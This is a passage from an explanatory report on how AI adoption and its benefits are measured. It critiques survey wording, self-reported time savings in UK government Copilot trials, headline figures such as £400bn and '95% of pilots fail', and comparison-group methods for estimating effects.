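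The new wording raised the measured rate of AI use by different amounts in different industries. Allen reports increases of 7.5 points, or 159%, in manufacturing and 10.6 points, or 47%, in professional services, which implies that manufacturing went from about 5% to 12% and professional services from about 23% to 33%. Under the old wording, a professional firm was nearly five times as likely as a manufacturer to report using AI. Under the new wording, it was less than three times as likely. No single multiplier can join the two series, because a manufacturer that used AI only to write job adverts would truthfully answer no to the old question and yes to the new one. A monitoring body that has to reword a question can avoid this problem by asking a random half of its sample the old version and the other half the new version for a few rounds.

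A second rewording followed within a year. Willison noticed that a presidential executive order led the bureau to ask about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this was formerly called AI, from the collection starting on 19 October 2026. The list of examples also changed. In the copy of the series kept by Kent Applied, the consultancy that published *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, the national rate was 24.6% in the last survey with the old term, then 24.2% and 25.0% in the next two. The rate had been rising by about half a point per survey since July, so the two new figures are between half a point and a point below trend. Confusion over the term could explain the gap, but it could also be ordinary variation, since the series fell by 1.4 points in a single survey the previous winter without any change of wording.

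### Why rates for the same country differ so much

Allen compares three US surveys from November or December 2025. The Census Bureau's survey covers firms, the Real-Time Population Survey covers individuals, and the Survey of Business Uncertainty, run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, covers senior executives. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* adds a useful figure, the Census result weighted by number of employees.

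| What the figure counts | Who answers | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that used AI in any business function in the past two weeks | Whoever fills in the Census form | 18% |
| The same answers, with each firm weighted by its number of employees | Whoever fills in the Census form | 32% |
| Workers who use generative AI at work | Workers | 41% |
| Workers employed by firms that use large language models | Senior executives | 54% |
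| Workers employed by firms that use any AI | Senior executives | 78% |

Weighting by employees matters because most firms are tiny and most people work for big ones. About 95% of US firms have fewer than 50 employees, but firms with 250 or more employ 56% of workers. Applying the October 2026 rates by firm size to those shares gives 23% of firms and 34% of employment, from identical answers. (The second figure is a little low, since it treats a company of 300 and a company of 300,000 as equally likely to use AI.)

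The share of workers whose firms use AI is also higher than the share who use it themselves. If 50 people in a company of 1,000 use a chatbot, an employment-weighted rate counts all 1,000. This probably accounts for much of the gap between 54% and 41%.

Allen thinks differences in samples and units of analysis are the biggest reason the surveys disagree. The employment-weighted Census figure, published a month after Allen's note, makes that hard to accept for the largest gap. Weighting raises the Census rate from 18% to 32%, still 46 points below the Atlanta Fed's 78%, even though both figures now use the same unit.

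One possible explanation for the remaining difference is who answers the survey. In late 2025, some 10% to 11% of Census respondents said they did not know whether their business used AI. The bureau keeps them in the total, so leaving them out would raise the 18% figure only to about 20%, and counting them all as users would raise it to less than 30%. Respondents who are confident but wrong are a bigger concern. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that workers used AI for their tasks in 23% of firms, although only 18% of firms reported using AI in a business function. An accounts clerk who fills in the form may not count a colleague's use of a chatbot as the firm using AI, while a chief executive may. Executives may also feel some pressure to say yes. Allen suggests that leaders once had reasons to play down AI use because of security concerns, and may now have reasons to play it up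 as a sign of efficiency.

The count also depends on how often someone must use AI to be included. In the Real-Time Population Survey, 41% of workers used generative AI at work at all, 35% had used it in the past week and 12% had used it every day. Any of the three could appear in a headline as the share of Americans who use AI at work.

Consultancy surveys produce the highest estimates of AI use. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) compare McKinsey's 2025 figure of 88%, from a paid internet survey, with about 9% from Census data, and attribute the nearly tenfold difference to survey design. This overstates the gap because the 9% dates from February 2024. Against the employment-weighted 32% for late 2025, the ratio is under three. Their concern that respondents in paid panels may not really be executives still stands, and one study they cite found that impostors could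 exceed 80% in surveys of hard-to-reach groups. Recruiters for the Atlanta Fed's survey phone executives first to confirm who they are, and respondents are not paid. However, executives who agree to answer a central bank's survey every month are unlikely to be typical either.

Spending records don't depend on who answers a survey. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, reports from Ramp's index that more than half of "all businesses" paid for an AI product in September 2026, when the Census rate was about 24%. But the series covers Ramp's own customers, as its full title states, and firms that choose a young financial-technology company for their cards may well be keener on software than most. The index also misses free tools and AI built into other products, so the customer base probably raises the rate while these omissions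 lower it.

European figures have the same problem. A European Commission survey found 42% of smaller and mid-sized firms using AI, but it also counted algorithmic management and came a year after Eurostat's figure of 20%. Telecompaper's *Over 4 in 10 European companies using AI* adds that a further 21% plan to adopt it. A monitoring body should count plans separately from use. TechInformed, summarising a US Bureau of Economic Analysis paper, reports that in 2023 American firms expected AI use to grow by over a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14%. By late 2025, expectations closely matched later use.

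### What AI companies' own records add

Surveys rely on what people remember and are willing to admit. AI companies can look at what people typed, and three have published studies that do so.

Anthropic began its Economic Index in February 2025. An automated system sorted conversations by the occupational task they resembled, without staff reading them. In the first edition, 37% of conversations matched tasks from computing and mathematical occupations. Users worked with the model in 57% of conversations, for instance to learn or to refine a draft, and handed the task over in the other 43%. In September 2025 the company added data from businesses that connect to Claude through their own software, where 77% of use involved handing tasks over.

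OpenAI's *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, found very different uses of AI. Only 4.2% of messages concerned programming, and by June 2025 nearly three-quarters had nothing to do with work. Microsoft's *Working with AI* (2025), by Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, covered 200,000 conversations between American users and the company's public Copilot chatbot in 2024. People mostly wanted help with gathering information and writing.

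Programmers favoured Claude, so a monitoring body that treated Anthropic's logs as representative of AI use at work would conclude that software engineers did a third of it. California's tracker has the same bias because its definition of occupational exposure is based on Claude. The first Anthropic report and the OpenAI study also covered only individual plans, which left out companies' own accounts, where much of the economically important use takes place. OpenAI excluded users who gave their age as under 18 and people who had opted out of having their chats used for training. Logs can show what share of use is programming, but they omit people who don't use the product, so estimating the share of the population that uses AI requires other data. Microsoft combined its own records with estimates of device market share and internet access, and estimated that about 16% of the world's people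 used generative AI in the second half of 2025. Each step of that calculation relies on an assumption that outsiders can't easily check.

The case for these records is still strong. They include AI use that workers hide from surveys, and they are available within weeks. They can also distinguish drafting a contract from checking one, a level of detail that would make a questionnaire too long. The Census Bureau needed a special supplement to learn that 57% of firms using AI used it in three or fewer business functions.

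A vendor won't publish everything. Its staff choose the product, the week, the categories and whether to release the study at all, and outside researchers can't rerun the analysis on the conversations. That leaves the same room for selection as the private leaderboard tests did. Announcing a regular schedule and fixed categories in advance would remove much of that freedom. Whether the law can compel vendors to disclose more depends on data access rules.

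### Use is not benefit, and starting is not staying

None of these rates measures whether AI helps. Yotzov and colleagues found that 69% of firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia used AI, and that 89% of executives saw no effect on labour productivity over the past three years. The executives who used it themselves averaged about 1.5 hours a week. A firm adds one to the count whether nobody uses the licences it bought, AI introduced errors into its invoices, or AI doubled its output.

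A correlation between AI adoption and productivity doesn't show that AI raised productivity. Colajanni (2026), in *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity*, finds that higher AI adoption goes with higher labour productivity in Europe. But Yotzov and colleagues find that more productive firms are more likely to use AI, which would produce the same pattern even if AI did nothing for them.

A rate of use also doesn't show how many users gave up. If 150 of 1,000 firms use AI one year and 200 the next, the published rate rises from 15% to 20%. That could mean that 50 firms started and none stopped, or that 140 started and 90 stopped, in which case 60% of the original users decided it wasn't worth having.

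The old Census series, which asked about AI use "in producing goods or services", dipped in the autumn of 2025. Holmes reported in *Census Bureau Says Corporate AI Adoption is Slowing* that use among firms with 250 or more employees had peaked in June at roughly 15%. In November The Economist estimated that the employment-weighted rate had fallen by a percentage point to 11%, and called demand "surprisingly flimsy". That was a net change in one narrow kind of use, and it could not show how many firms had stopped. Under the broader question that replaced the old one, use by firms with 250 or more employees rose from around 30% in February 2026 to 40.7% in early October. The bureau no longer asks the old question, so it is impossible to know whether the narrower kind of use recovered.

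Direct counts of abandonment are scarce, and most come from companies with something to sell. In a 2025 survey by S&P Global Market Intelligence, a research firm, 42% of companies said they had abandoned most of their AI initiatives, up from 17% a year earlier, and the average organisation had scrapped 46% of its trial projects before putting them into use. These figures count abandoned projects, and a company that drops nine pilots and keeps one is still an AI user, and may be a satisfied one. Workers can also stop using AI while their company continues. Fortune (2026) reports a survey of 3,750 executives and employees for WalkMe, which sells software that helps staff use other software. In it, 54% of workers had bypassed their company's AI tools in the past 30 days and done the work by hand, though a worker who did this once may still use the tools regularly.

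The Census Bureau already has most of what a proper count would need. It questions the same businesses up to five times a year, so it could report what share of the firms that answered yes in one round answered no in the next. The two-week window would make some occasional users look as if they had stopped, so a sensible rule would wait for two consecutive noes, the second about six months after the last yes, and then ask the firm why it stopped. The bureau's supplement already asks non-users why they don't use AI. Businesses that close need a separate line in the count, because a restaurant that shuts when its lease runs out has not rejected its booking chatbot. The bureau already asks owners of closed businesses to email the month and year of closure.

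## Case collections and self-reported gains

A ministry can use AI every day without benefiting from it, so monitoring bodies also gather evidence of benefits. Much of this evidence comes from catalogues of projects and from *self-reported gains*, benefits such as time saved that users or project owners state but nobody measures. Several people may relay this evidence before a minister quotes it, and the caveats tend to get lost.

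### The EU's catalogue of government AI projects

Public Sector Tech Watch is an online collection of projects in which European public administrations use AI and other new technologies. The European Commission's digital department developed it with help from the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house research service, so that administrations, companies and researchers could learn from each other. A copy of the Joint Research Centre's *Public Sector Tech Watch Latest Dataset Of Selected Cases* from April 2025 has 1,668 entries.

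The Joint Research Centre (2023) listed national repositories, research studies, news articles and answers to its own survey as sources for its case collection. All of these favour projects that somebody wanted to talk about. Agencies choose whether to answer a survey, and journalists are more likely to cover a launch than a quiet shutdown.

In 2023 the Joint Research Centre classified 38% of its AI cases as implemented, 30% as pilots, 25% as in development, 3% as planned and 4% as no longer in use. The 4% probably understates the failure rate, because failed projects are less likely to enter the collection and entries can go out of date. A pilot that entered in 2021 and ended in 2022 is still listed as a pilot until somebody corrects the entry. The dataset has a field for the year a project ended, and the centre's *Public Sector Tech Watch latest dataset of selected cases* (2023) invites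 readers to point out mistakes, but an agency that has dropped a project has little reason to report it.

The centre acknowledges these limits. It warned users not to treat the collection's predecessor, *Selected AI cases in the public sector* (2021), as "a complete and systematic inventory", and it calls the current dataset a work in progress. It also said in 2023 that the figures don't allow comparisons between countries. A country with many entries may simply have a good national register.

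The Policy Innovation Lab, a South African university group, built on the collection by picking out the AI tools it thought most relevant to South Africa and adding examples from elsewhere. That is a sensible way to give officials ideas, but any percentage calculated from the result would reflect two rounds of selection. The Commission could fix the stale entries fairly cheaply by drawing a hundred old "pilots" at random and asking each agency whether the system still runs, though this wouldn't find projects that were never entered.

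### How 26 minutes a day became 1,130 people

The most quoted British figure on the benefits of AI in government, an average saving of 26 minutes a day, comes from a multiple-choice survey question. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reports on a trial in which 20,000 civil servants received licences for Copilot, an AI assistant built into Word, Outlook and Teams, for the last three months of 2024. Towards the end, the service surveyed them, and 7,115 replied. One question asked how much time Copilot saved them on an average day, with options from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour". The service calculated the average using the midpoint of each band and 60 minutes for the top band.

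The answer options did not include lost time, so someone whom Copilot slowed down by ten minutes a day had to tick the same box as someone who saved three minutes. This raises the average, although capping the top band at an hour lowers it. Respondents were also unusually active. Only 2% of them had not used the tool at all, while Microsoft's usage data showed that about a fifth of licence holders had been inactive in the previous 30 days. The two measures cover different periods, but that can hardly explain a tenfold difference.

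The UK government press release *Landmark government trial shows AI could save civil servants nearly 2 weeks* publicised the figure in June 2025 and said the savings were equivalent to giving 1,130 people a full year back. That total matches 20,000 people saving 13 days each, divided by about 230 working days in a year. But only 7,115 people had reported how much time they saved, if any, and their answers account for about 400 of the 1,130. The other 730 or so depend on the savings of people who didn't reply, which are unknown. The notes to editors describe the figure as an average across "the full cohort of 20,000 individuals". If those who didn't reply had saved nothing, that average would have been 9 minutes. They probably saved something, but there is no reason to think they saved as much as those who replied.

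The release also described 13 days as "nearly 2 working weeks". Thirteen working days are more than two and a half working weeks, so somebody seems to have read them as calendar days. The mistake made the government's result look worse, which suggests carelessness more than spin.

The release that gave the number also included success stories, which the Government Digital Service had asked departments to supply. In one, a work coach (an adviser to jobseekers) at the Department for Work and Pensions used Copilot to help a self-employed customer with social media posts, and the customer had seven new bookings within a week. Nobody can know how many would have come anyway. The department later wrote that frontline staff, such as those in Jobcentres, had no access to Copilot during its trial, which covered the same months. Perhaps the coach worked in a head office or had a licence from another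 scheme, but the release gives no name, place or date that would let a reader check.

The government presented the trial's results alongside its target of saving £45 billion by modernising public services. Microsoft then used the trial in its marketing, reporting savings of more than 25 minutes a day, though it described the source more carefully than the government had, as a "user perception study".

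### What one department found when it looked closer

The Department for Business and Trade took part in that experiment and also studied its own 1,000 licences. Its report, *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), relied mainly on a diary that licence holders kept for one week. For every use of Copilot, they wrote down how long the task took, how long they thought it would have taken without Copilot, whether they used the output, and whether they would have done the task without the tool. The department received 300 usable diaries covering 1,424 tasks.

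The last two questions can turn an apparent saving into a loss. Suppose an official spends half an hour generating a picture for a briefing and guesses that making it by hand would have taken two hours. The simple calculation gives a saving of an hour and a half. But if the official would never have made a picture otherwise, or didn't use it, the official has lost half an hour using Copilot, and the department counted it that way.

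| Task | Hours saved per task, as reported | After removing unused outputs and extra tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting documents | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Summarising research | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Data analysis | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Brainstorming | 2.1 | 0.5 |
| Generating images | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Scheduling | 0 | −0.6 |

The department published no daily average, but multiplying its figures by the number of times people did each task gives one. The reported savings come to nearly an hour per person per working day. After the adjustments they come to about 24 minutes, close to the cross-government figure of 26. Users in the two studies therefore gave similar answers, although press coverage treated one study as good news about Copilot and the other as bad news. The studies differed mainly in what the officials running them did with those answers.

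The department observed six Copilot users and five non-users doing short tasks, and an analyst scored the results without knowing who had used the tool. Copilot users summarised reports more accurately and in under 13 minutes, against nearly 42 for non-users. They made slides almost 8 minutes faster, but their slides scored 1.5 out of 5 for accuracy, while the non-users' slides scored 5. They were slower and worse at data analysis in Excel. Emails took 7 minutes 30 seconds with Copilot and 7 minutes 43 seconds without it, whereas the saving recorded in the diaries was about 12 minutes per email. Eleven people are far too few to settle anything, and the two groups may have differed in skill, but the result for data analysis contradicts the diaries.

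Colleagues without licences also told the department that they had noticed no improvement in the productivity of those who had them. The department concluded that it had no robust evidence that the time savings were making anyone more productive, adding that this hadn't been a key aim and that it had collected little data on it. Negative findings can lose their caveats as easily as positive ones. The headline of Civil Service World's *Copilot* (2025) announced "no productivity improvement", which is a different claim from having no robust evidence of one, although the article itself reported the conclusion correctly.

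The diaries also have a selection problem. The department gave about 70% of licences to volunteers and the rest to randomly chosen staff, but 82% of the diaries came from volunteers, who were about twice as likely to return one (roughly 35% against 18%). The department found no significant difference in satisfaction between the two groups, so it didn't weight the results. But that comparison includes only the 54 or so randomly chosen staff who returned a diary, and the views of those who didn't are unknown.

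The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) surveyed 1,716 Copilot users and 2,535 non-users. After adjusting for differences in job, grade and enthusiasm for AI, it estimated that Copilot saved users 19 minutes a day. The department cautioned that licences had gone to volunteers and to people whom colleagues nominated, that it had no measurements from before the trial, and that every outcome was self-reported.

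### Why people misjudge the time they save

To say how much time a tool saved, a person has to estimate how long the task would have taken without it, and that estimate can be badly wrong. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, asked 16 experienced programmers to list 246 real tasks from software projects they knew well. The researchers randomly chose the tasks on which the programmers could use AI. Beforehand, the programmers expected AI to cut the time a task took by 24%. Afterwards they believed it had cut the time by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI.

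The programmers logged their own task times, so the measurement is also a kind of self-report. But noting how long a finished task took is much easier than guessing how long it would have taken under other conditions, and the researchers had screen recordings of much of the work. Months of experience barely changed the programmers' beliefs. Among outside experts, economists predicted a 39% cut in task time and machine-learning researchers 38%, so a monitoring body that replaced its user survey with an expert panel would have been even further off.

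The slowdown found in the 2025 trial is out of date. In February, METR (2026) reported a second trial with newer tools, in which ten of the original programmers took 18% less time with AI and 47 new recruits took 4% less. Both estimates were uncertain enough that there may have been no effect. METR believes that AI now speeds programmers up and that the trial probably underestimates the time saved, because many programmers who value AI most no longer agree to work without it. The gap between believed and measured gains is harder to update. In May, METR wrote that the 2025 trial was the only study it knew of that had compared a survey with an experiment on the same people.

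That remark came in METR's (2026) report on a survey of 349 technical workers. Their median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. When asked how much more *value* AI let them produce, they gave a median of 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. A scientist might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but the dashboard may hardly matter to the project. The Department for Business and Trade had the same problem with its extra tasks.

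METR warned against taking even the lower numbers literally. Only about 2% of the people it emailed took part. Its own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 result, and they may have overcorrected for it. METR also examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

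Experiments on small tasks suggest that people overestimate the time AI saves mainly because they underestimate how long they will take with it. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, studied 2,691 people doing things like arithmetic or naming Olympic medallists. People expected AI to save them 55.7 seconds per task, and it saved 7.5. They predicted their time without AI quite accurately (99 seconds, against an actual 94), but they expected to take 43 seconds with AI and took 86. Writing the prompt alone took 49 seconds on average. In a further experiment, people who had just used AI overestimated its speed more than people who hadn't.

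If people misjudge time on longer office tasks the way they do on arithmetic, their larger error is in estimating how long they spent with the tool, and a diary in which they log that time removes it. A single question at the end of a three-month trial leaves both that error and the smaller one, which is in guessing how long the work would have taken unaided. But programmers' tasks took two hours on average, and nobody has shown that people can guess the unaided time for those as well as they can for arithmetic.

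### The £400 billion estimate

Ministers also quote figures that no user reported and nobody observed. The UK government's AI Opportunities Action Plan, published in January 2025, put the potential gain from AI at £400 billion by 2030. In October 2026 Ben Spencer, an opposition spokesman on AI, asked in Parliament what evidence supported the figure. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that it came from a 2023 report that Google had commissioned from the consultancy Public First (Stan, 2026, *UK now puts AI's 2030 boost at £120bn*).

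The UK government's *Executive summary with introduction and next steps* (2025), part of a study of AI skills, named the Google report in its opening lines but changed its claim. Google and Public First had written that AI could create *over* £400 billion "under the right conditions". The government's version said AI could boost the economy by *up to* £400 billion, which turned a minimum into a maximum and dropped the conditions. Google sells AI, so it has an interest in a large estimate. That doesn't make the estimate wrong, but it is a reason to check the method before adopting the figure, and readers of a government plan will assume that somebody has.

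The government now uses a range of £55 billion to £140 billion a year by 2030, with a central estimate of £120 billion. Narayan called the new estimates "hugely uncertain" and didn't withdraw the old one. DSIT's *AI Skills Boost* (2026), an explainer from the UK's technology ministry, sets out the calculation. The middle scenario goes like this:

1. The OECD estimates that AI could add 0.97% a year to labour productivity, which compounds to 10.1% over the ten years to 2034.
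2. The ministry assumes that adoption grows by a constant factor each year, from 5% in 2024 to 47% in 2034. That puts it at 19.2% in 2030, or 40.8% of its final level.
3. It assumes that the productivity gain arrives in step with adoption, so by 2030 the gain is 40.8% of 10.1%, or 4.1%.
4. It multiplies 4.1% by the expected size of the economy in 2030, £2,840 billion, and gets £117 billion.

This is also a projection, and it depends heavily on assumptions. For example, the constant growth factor puts most of the adoption into the last few years. If adoption instead rose in a straight line from 5% to 47%, it would reach about 30% in 2030 and the gain would be about £184 billion, above the top of the official range. The 5% starting point is uncertain too, because adoption rates depend so much on the question asked. The advantage of the new estimate is that anyone can see and change these steps,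 and nobody with a product to sell paid for it.

### The claim that 95% of pilots fail

Pessimistic numbers can also be repeated without their definitions. In August 2025 news outlets around the world reported that 95% of generative AI pilots at companies were failing. The source was *The GenAI Divide* (2025), by Challapally, Pease and colleagues at Project NANDA, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology group that works on AI agents. They interviewed people from 52 organisations, surveyed 153 business leaders at industry conferences and reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI projects.

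The 95% figure concerned AI tools built for a particular business task. About 60% of organisations had looked into such tools, 20% had piloted one and 5% had put one into successful use. The 95% therefore includes the 80% of organisations that never ran a pilot, half of which had never considered a tool. Among those that ran a pilot, a quarter succeeded. For general chatbots such as ChatGPT, the same study found that 50% of organisations had run a pilot and 40% had succeeded, a success rate of 80% among those that ran one.

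The definition of success was also strict, requiring users or executives to have reported a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit. A tool that saved a little time, or one whose benefits nobody had mentioned yet, didn't qualify. This is like assuming that all 750 unreported pilots in the earlier example of 1,000 failed, which gives the lowest possible success rate, not the most likely one.

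The sample can't support a precise figure, since five per cent of 52 organisations is only two or three. People who go to industry conferences aren't typical of business leaders, and the researchers described the numbers as a rough guide from interviews. They blamed the failures largely on tools that don't learn from their users, and their own project works on AI agents that might fill this gap. A success rate of a quarter is still low, though it may be about right for 2025.

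### Lists meant to be complete

A monitoring body could avoid many of these problems if it had a list of every project, including unremarkable and failed ones. The United States has tried to make such a list for its federal government. An executive order of December 2020 told agencies to publish an inventory of their AI uses each year, whether or not those uses were going well, so the inventories should be much less skewed toward successes than a collection of volunteered cases. The 2024 edition also had a category for retired systems.

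The inventory is still incomplete. The order exempted AI research and AI in defence and national security systems. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed 23 agencies in *Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Twenty of them had reported about 1,200 current and planned uses in total, but only five of those 20 had given complete information on every use. The auditors later found that one of the two cybersecurity uses on the Department of Homeland Security's list wasn't AI. The combined list for 2024 grew by several hundred entries within weeks of publication as more reports came in, so a researcher who downloaded it early would have missed those entries.

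Growth in such a list is hard to interpret because it mixes new AI uses with better reporting of old ones. The list is still much more useful than a showcase. If it is reasonably full, a monitoring body can draw a random sample and find out what became of each sampled system, including those that agencies have stopped mentioning.

Where no list exists, researchers can search for failures. The Data Justice Lab at Cardiff University did this for *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022), which found 61 automated systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused or cancelled. They included tools for detecting benefit fraud, assessing risks to children and predicting crime. Some agencies had decided that a system didn't work well enough, and others acted under pressure from lawsuits, press investigations or protests.

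The 61 cases don't give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many systems those governments were running. They are also skewed towards cancellations that somebody made public, so they probably don't include tools that staff quietly stopped using. But they fill a gap in catalogues such as Public Sector Tech Watch, where an official can find a fraud-detection system without learning that three others ended in court.

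### What case studies are good for

Monitoring bodies should still collect stories, because a case study can show how something works, which a percentage can't. The Department for Business and Trade learned from its interviews that a colleague with a hearing disability could relax in meetings because Copilot kept a record, and that people writing in a second language felt more confident. The diary had no question that would have revealed the gain in confidence. Some interviewees said they used the time they saved for more strategic work, while others said they attended training sessions or took a lunchtime walk.

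One case can also disprove a general claim. A hospital that has run an AI system safely for five years shows that safe operation is possible, and a cancelled system shows that a vendor's assurances were not enough. Selection bias doesn't weaken these arguments as long as the facts of the case are right. It becomes a problem when someone counts the cases, or copies a practice because every project in the catalogue shares it, since the failed projects may have shared it too.

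Cases are also more informative when the monitoring body chooses them by a stated rule. It could draw ten projects at random from a full list, or match each success with a failure of similar size and purpose, and write up whatever it finds. The write-up should say who proposed the case, what the body checked itself, and what it accepted from the project's owner without checking. For the Copilot work coach, the body would have had to give the office and date and check the customer's bookings for the weeks before.

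## Estimating what AI changed: comparison groups and their limits

Suppose the monitoring body does check the work coach's story and finds that the customer had one booking in the week before Copilot wrote the social media posts and seven in the week after. Copilot may not have caused the increase. The customer's trade may pick up at that time every year, or the coach might have written equally good posts unaided. *Limitations of Econometric Evaluation of Nonrandomized Residential Energy Efficiency Programs*, an article on Californian energy rebates, notes that "there is no way to directly measure something that did not happen". Researchers have to estimate the counterfactual instead, usually from a comparison group of people or firms without the AI system.

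### The gap that would have existed anyway

Let *D* be 1 for a firm that uses AI and 0 for one that doesn't. Every firm has two possible results, *Y*(1) with AI and *Y*(0) without it, and we only ever see one of them. The gap between users and non-users splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{E[Y(1)\mid D=1]-E[Y(0)\mid D=0]}_{\text{observed gap}}=\underbrace{E[Y(1)-Y(0)\mid D=1]}_{\text{effect on adopters}}+\underbrace{E[Y(0)\mid D=1]-E[Y(0)\mid D=0]}_{\text{gap that would have existed anyway}}$$

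*E* means the average and the vertical bar means "among", so E[*Y*(0) | *D* = 1] is the average result that adopters would have had without AI. The right-hand side both subtracts and adds that quantity, so the equation always holds. The second part is selection bias, this time from firms choosing whether to use AI rather than whether to send a report.

Suppose a group of firms produced €106,000 per worker before adopting AI and €110,000 a year later, while firms that didn't adopt it went from €98,000 to €100,000. A press release claim that firms using AI are 10% more productive would be true, but €8,000 of the €10,000 gap existed before any firm adopted AI. If the adopters would have grown by €2,000 without AI, as the other firms did, they would have reached €108,000, so the effect of AI is €2,000. Comparing only the adopters before and after would give an effect of €4,000, because it would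 credit AI with growth that the other firms also had.

Pulito, Pytlikova and colleagues (2026) found in *Who Adopts AI?* that larger Danish firms and those with better digital infrastructure were more likely to adopt AI. Existing differences between firms can also make adopters look worse. If failing firms turned to AI, a raw comparison would hide a real benefit.

### Ways to build a comparison group

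Suppose 1,000 offices want an AI assistant and the ministry has licences for 500, so it assigns them at random by lottery. Only chance separates the winners from the losers, so on average the two groups would have done about equally well without the assistant, and the difference between them afterwards estimates its effect. Some winners may never use the tool, though, and comparing only those who do with the losers brings back self-selection. The usual remedy is to compare all winners with all losers, then divide the difference by the share of winners who use the assistant. If winners save 3 minutes a day on average and 60% of them use it, the saving among users is 3 / 0.6, or 5 minutes, provided that an unused licence changes nothing and no losers got a licence. This also works only if the winners' licences don't affect the losers. If winners share AI-written templates with losing offices,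 the losers benefit too, and the measured effect is too small.

Ministries often plan to give a tool to every office, which rules out a permanent comparison group, but they can still decide by lottery which offices get it first. If 50 of 200 offices get the tool each quarter, the ministry can compare 50 offices that have it with 150 that don't in the first quarter, 100 with 100 in the second and 150 with 50 in the third. After that every office has the tool, so the design can't detect effects that take years to appear. It also assumes that waiting offices carry on as normal, but they might postpone buying other software because the tool is coming, or get impatient and start using a free chatbot. The minister also has to keep to the lottery order and not move a favoured office to the front.

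When AI use was not randomly assigned, the most common method is *difference-in-differences*, which the example uses. It subtracts the change among the others (2) from the change among adopters (4) and treats the remainder as the effect. The two groups can start at different levels, but the method assumes that without AI they would have changed by the same amount. If they would instead have grown by the same *percentage*, the adopters would have reached 108.2 without AI, and the estimated effect would fall from 2 to 1.8. The gap between the two estimates grows when the groups start far apart.

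A bigger danger is that the adopters were already growing faster. Suppose the adopters had produced 102 a year earlier and the others 96. The adopters then gained 4 in the year before they had any AI, while the others gained 2. Difference-in-differences gives an "effect" of 2 for that year as well, when the true effect must have been zero. Researchers call this check a placebo test, and the example fails it. One fix is to compare each group with its own earlier trend. Both groups ended where their trends were heading, the adopters at 110 and the others at 100, so the estimated effect is zero. This fix assumes the earlier trends would have continued.

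A comparison is more convincing when an outside decision, rather than the firms' own choice, changed who had AI. *AIDev* (2026), a paper on coding agents, cites a study of a temporary regional restriction on access to language models, which estimated that productivity fell by 6.4% during the ban. But that estimate is for people who had already built their habits around the tool and suddenly lost it, and their loss may be larger than the gain to someone just starting to use it.

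A grant programme's cut-off score can also create a comparison group by accident. Suppose a programme funds every application that scores at least 70 out of 100. Funded firms grow by 9% over the next two years and rejected ones by 3%, but good firms write good applications, so much of that gap may have existed anyway. The difference between a score of 69 and one of 71, however, may be mostly chance in the assessor's marking. If firms that scored 71 grew by 6.5% and those that scored 69 by 5.5%, the grant added about 1 percentage point. This method is called *regression discontinuity* because researchers fit a line through the results on each side of the cut-off and measure the jump between them. It fails if someone can push an application over the cut-off. Many scores of exactly 70 and very few of 69 are a warning that assessors have been rounding up applications they favour. The estimate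 also applies only to firms near the cut-off, not to one that scored 95 and might have bought the software with its own money. The programme also needs results from the rejected firms, with which it has no contract.

When there is no lottery or score to use, researchers fall back on *matching*. They pair each adopter with a non-adopter of the same industry, size and age, or give more weight to the non-adopters that most resemble the adopters. Matching assumes that the recorded characteristics cover everything that affects both adoption and results, but registers don't record traits such as a manager's ambition, which may affect both. The choice of characteristics can also change the estimate substantially. Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026), in *Prompting Change*, slides for a conference at the Bank of England, compared Danish firms that first used AI in 2023 with firms that never had. Employment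 at the adopters fell about 8% below its earlier trend over two years. The shortfall grew to about 14% when the researchers reweighted the non-adopters to match the adopters' earlier size, wage bill, hours and hourly pay.

*Synthetic control* is related to matching but uses a longer history. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) applied it to engineers at Microsoft, where all three researchers work. The adopters were engineers who used the coding agents Claude Code or Copilot CLI in the week of 5 January 2026. The researchers used a statistical model to combine engineers who never used either agent into a mixture whose output had tracked the adopters' over the previous 15 months. They then used that mixture to predict the adopters' output up to the end of April. The adopters merged 24% more pull requests (changes accepted into the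 shared code) than predicted, with a range of 14.5% to 33.7%. In a placebo test with a pretend start date in October 2025, the estimate was −1.1%, so the adopters don't seem to have been pulling ahead already.

The placebo test can't rule out a cause that began in January. A team that starts a big project in the new year may both try new tools and merge more code, and Murphy-Hill and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't remove shocks of this kind. The comparison group is also weak because it is defined by what its members did later. Engineers who hadn't used either tool by the end of April probably include some who no longer had much coding to do, which would make the adopters look better by comparison. Microsoft gave Claude Code to certain divisions and individuals first. Choosing the order at random would have removed most of these doubts.

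### Employment at Danish firms that adopted AI

Denmark has the best data so far on what happens to employment after a firm adopts AI, partly because Statistics Denmark kept asking firms about AI in 2022, when Eurostat dropped those questions from its survey. Researchers can therefore tell which Danish firms first used AI in 2023. Elsewhere in Europe, a firm that reported using AI in 2023 might have started at any point since the last survey that included the questions.

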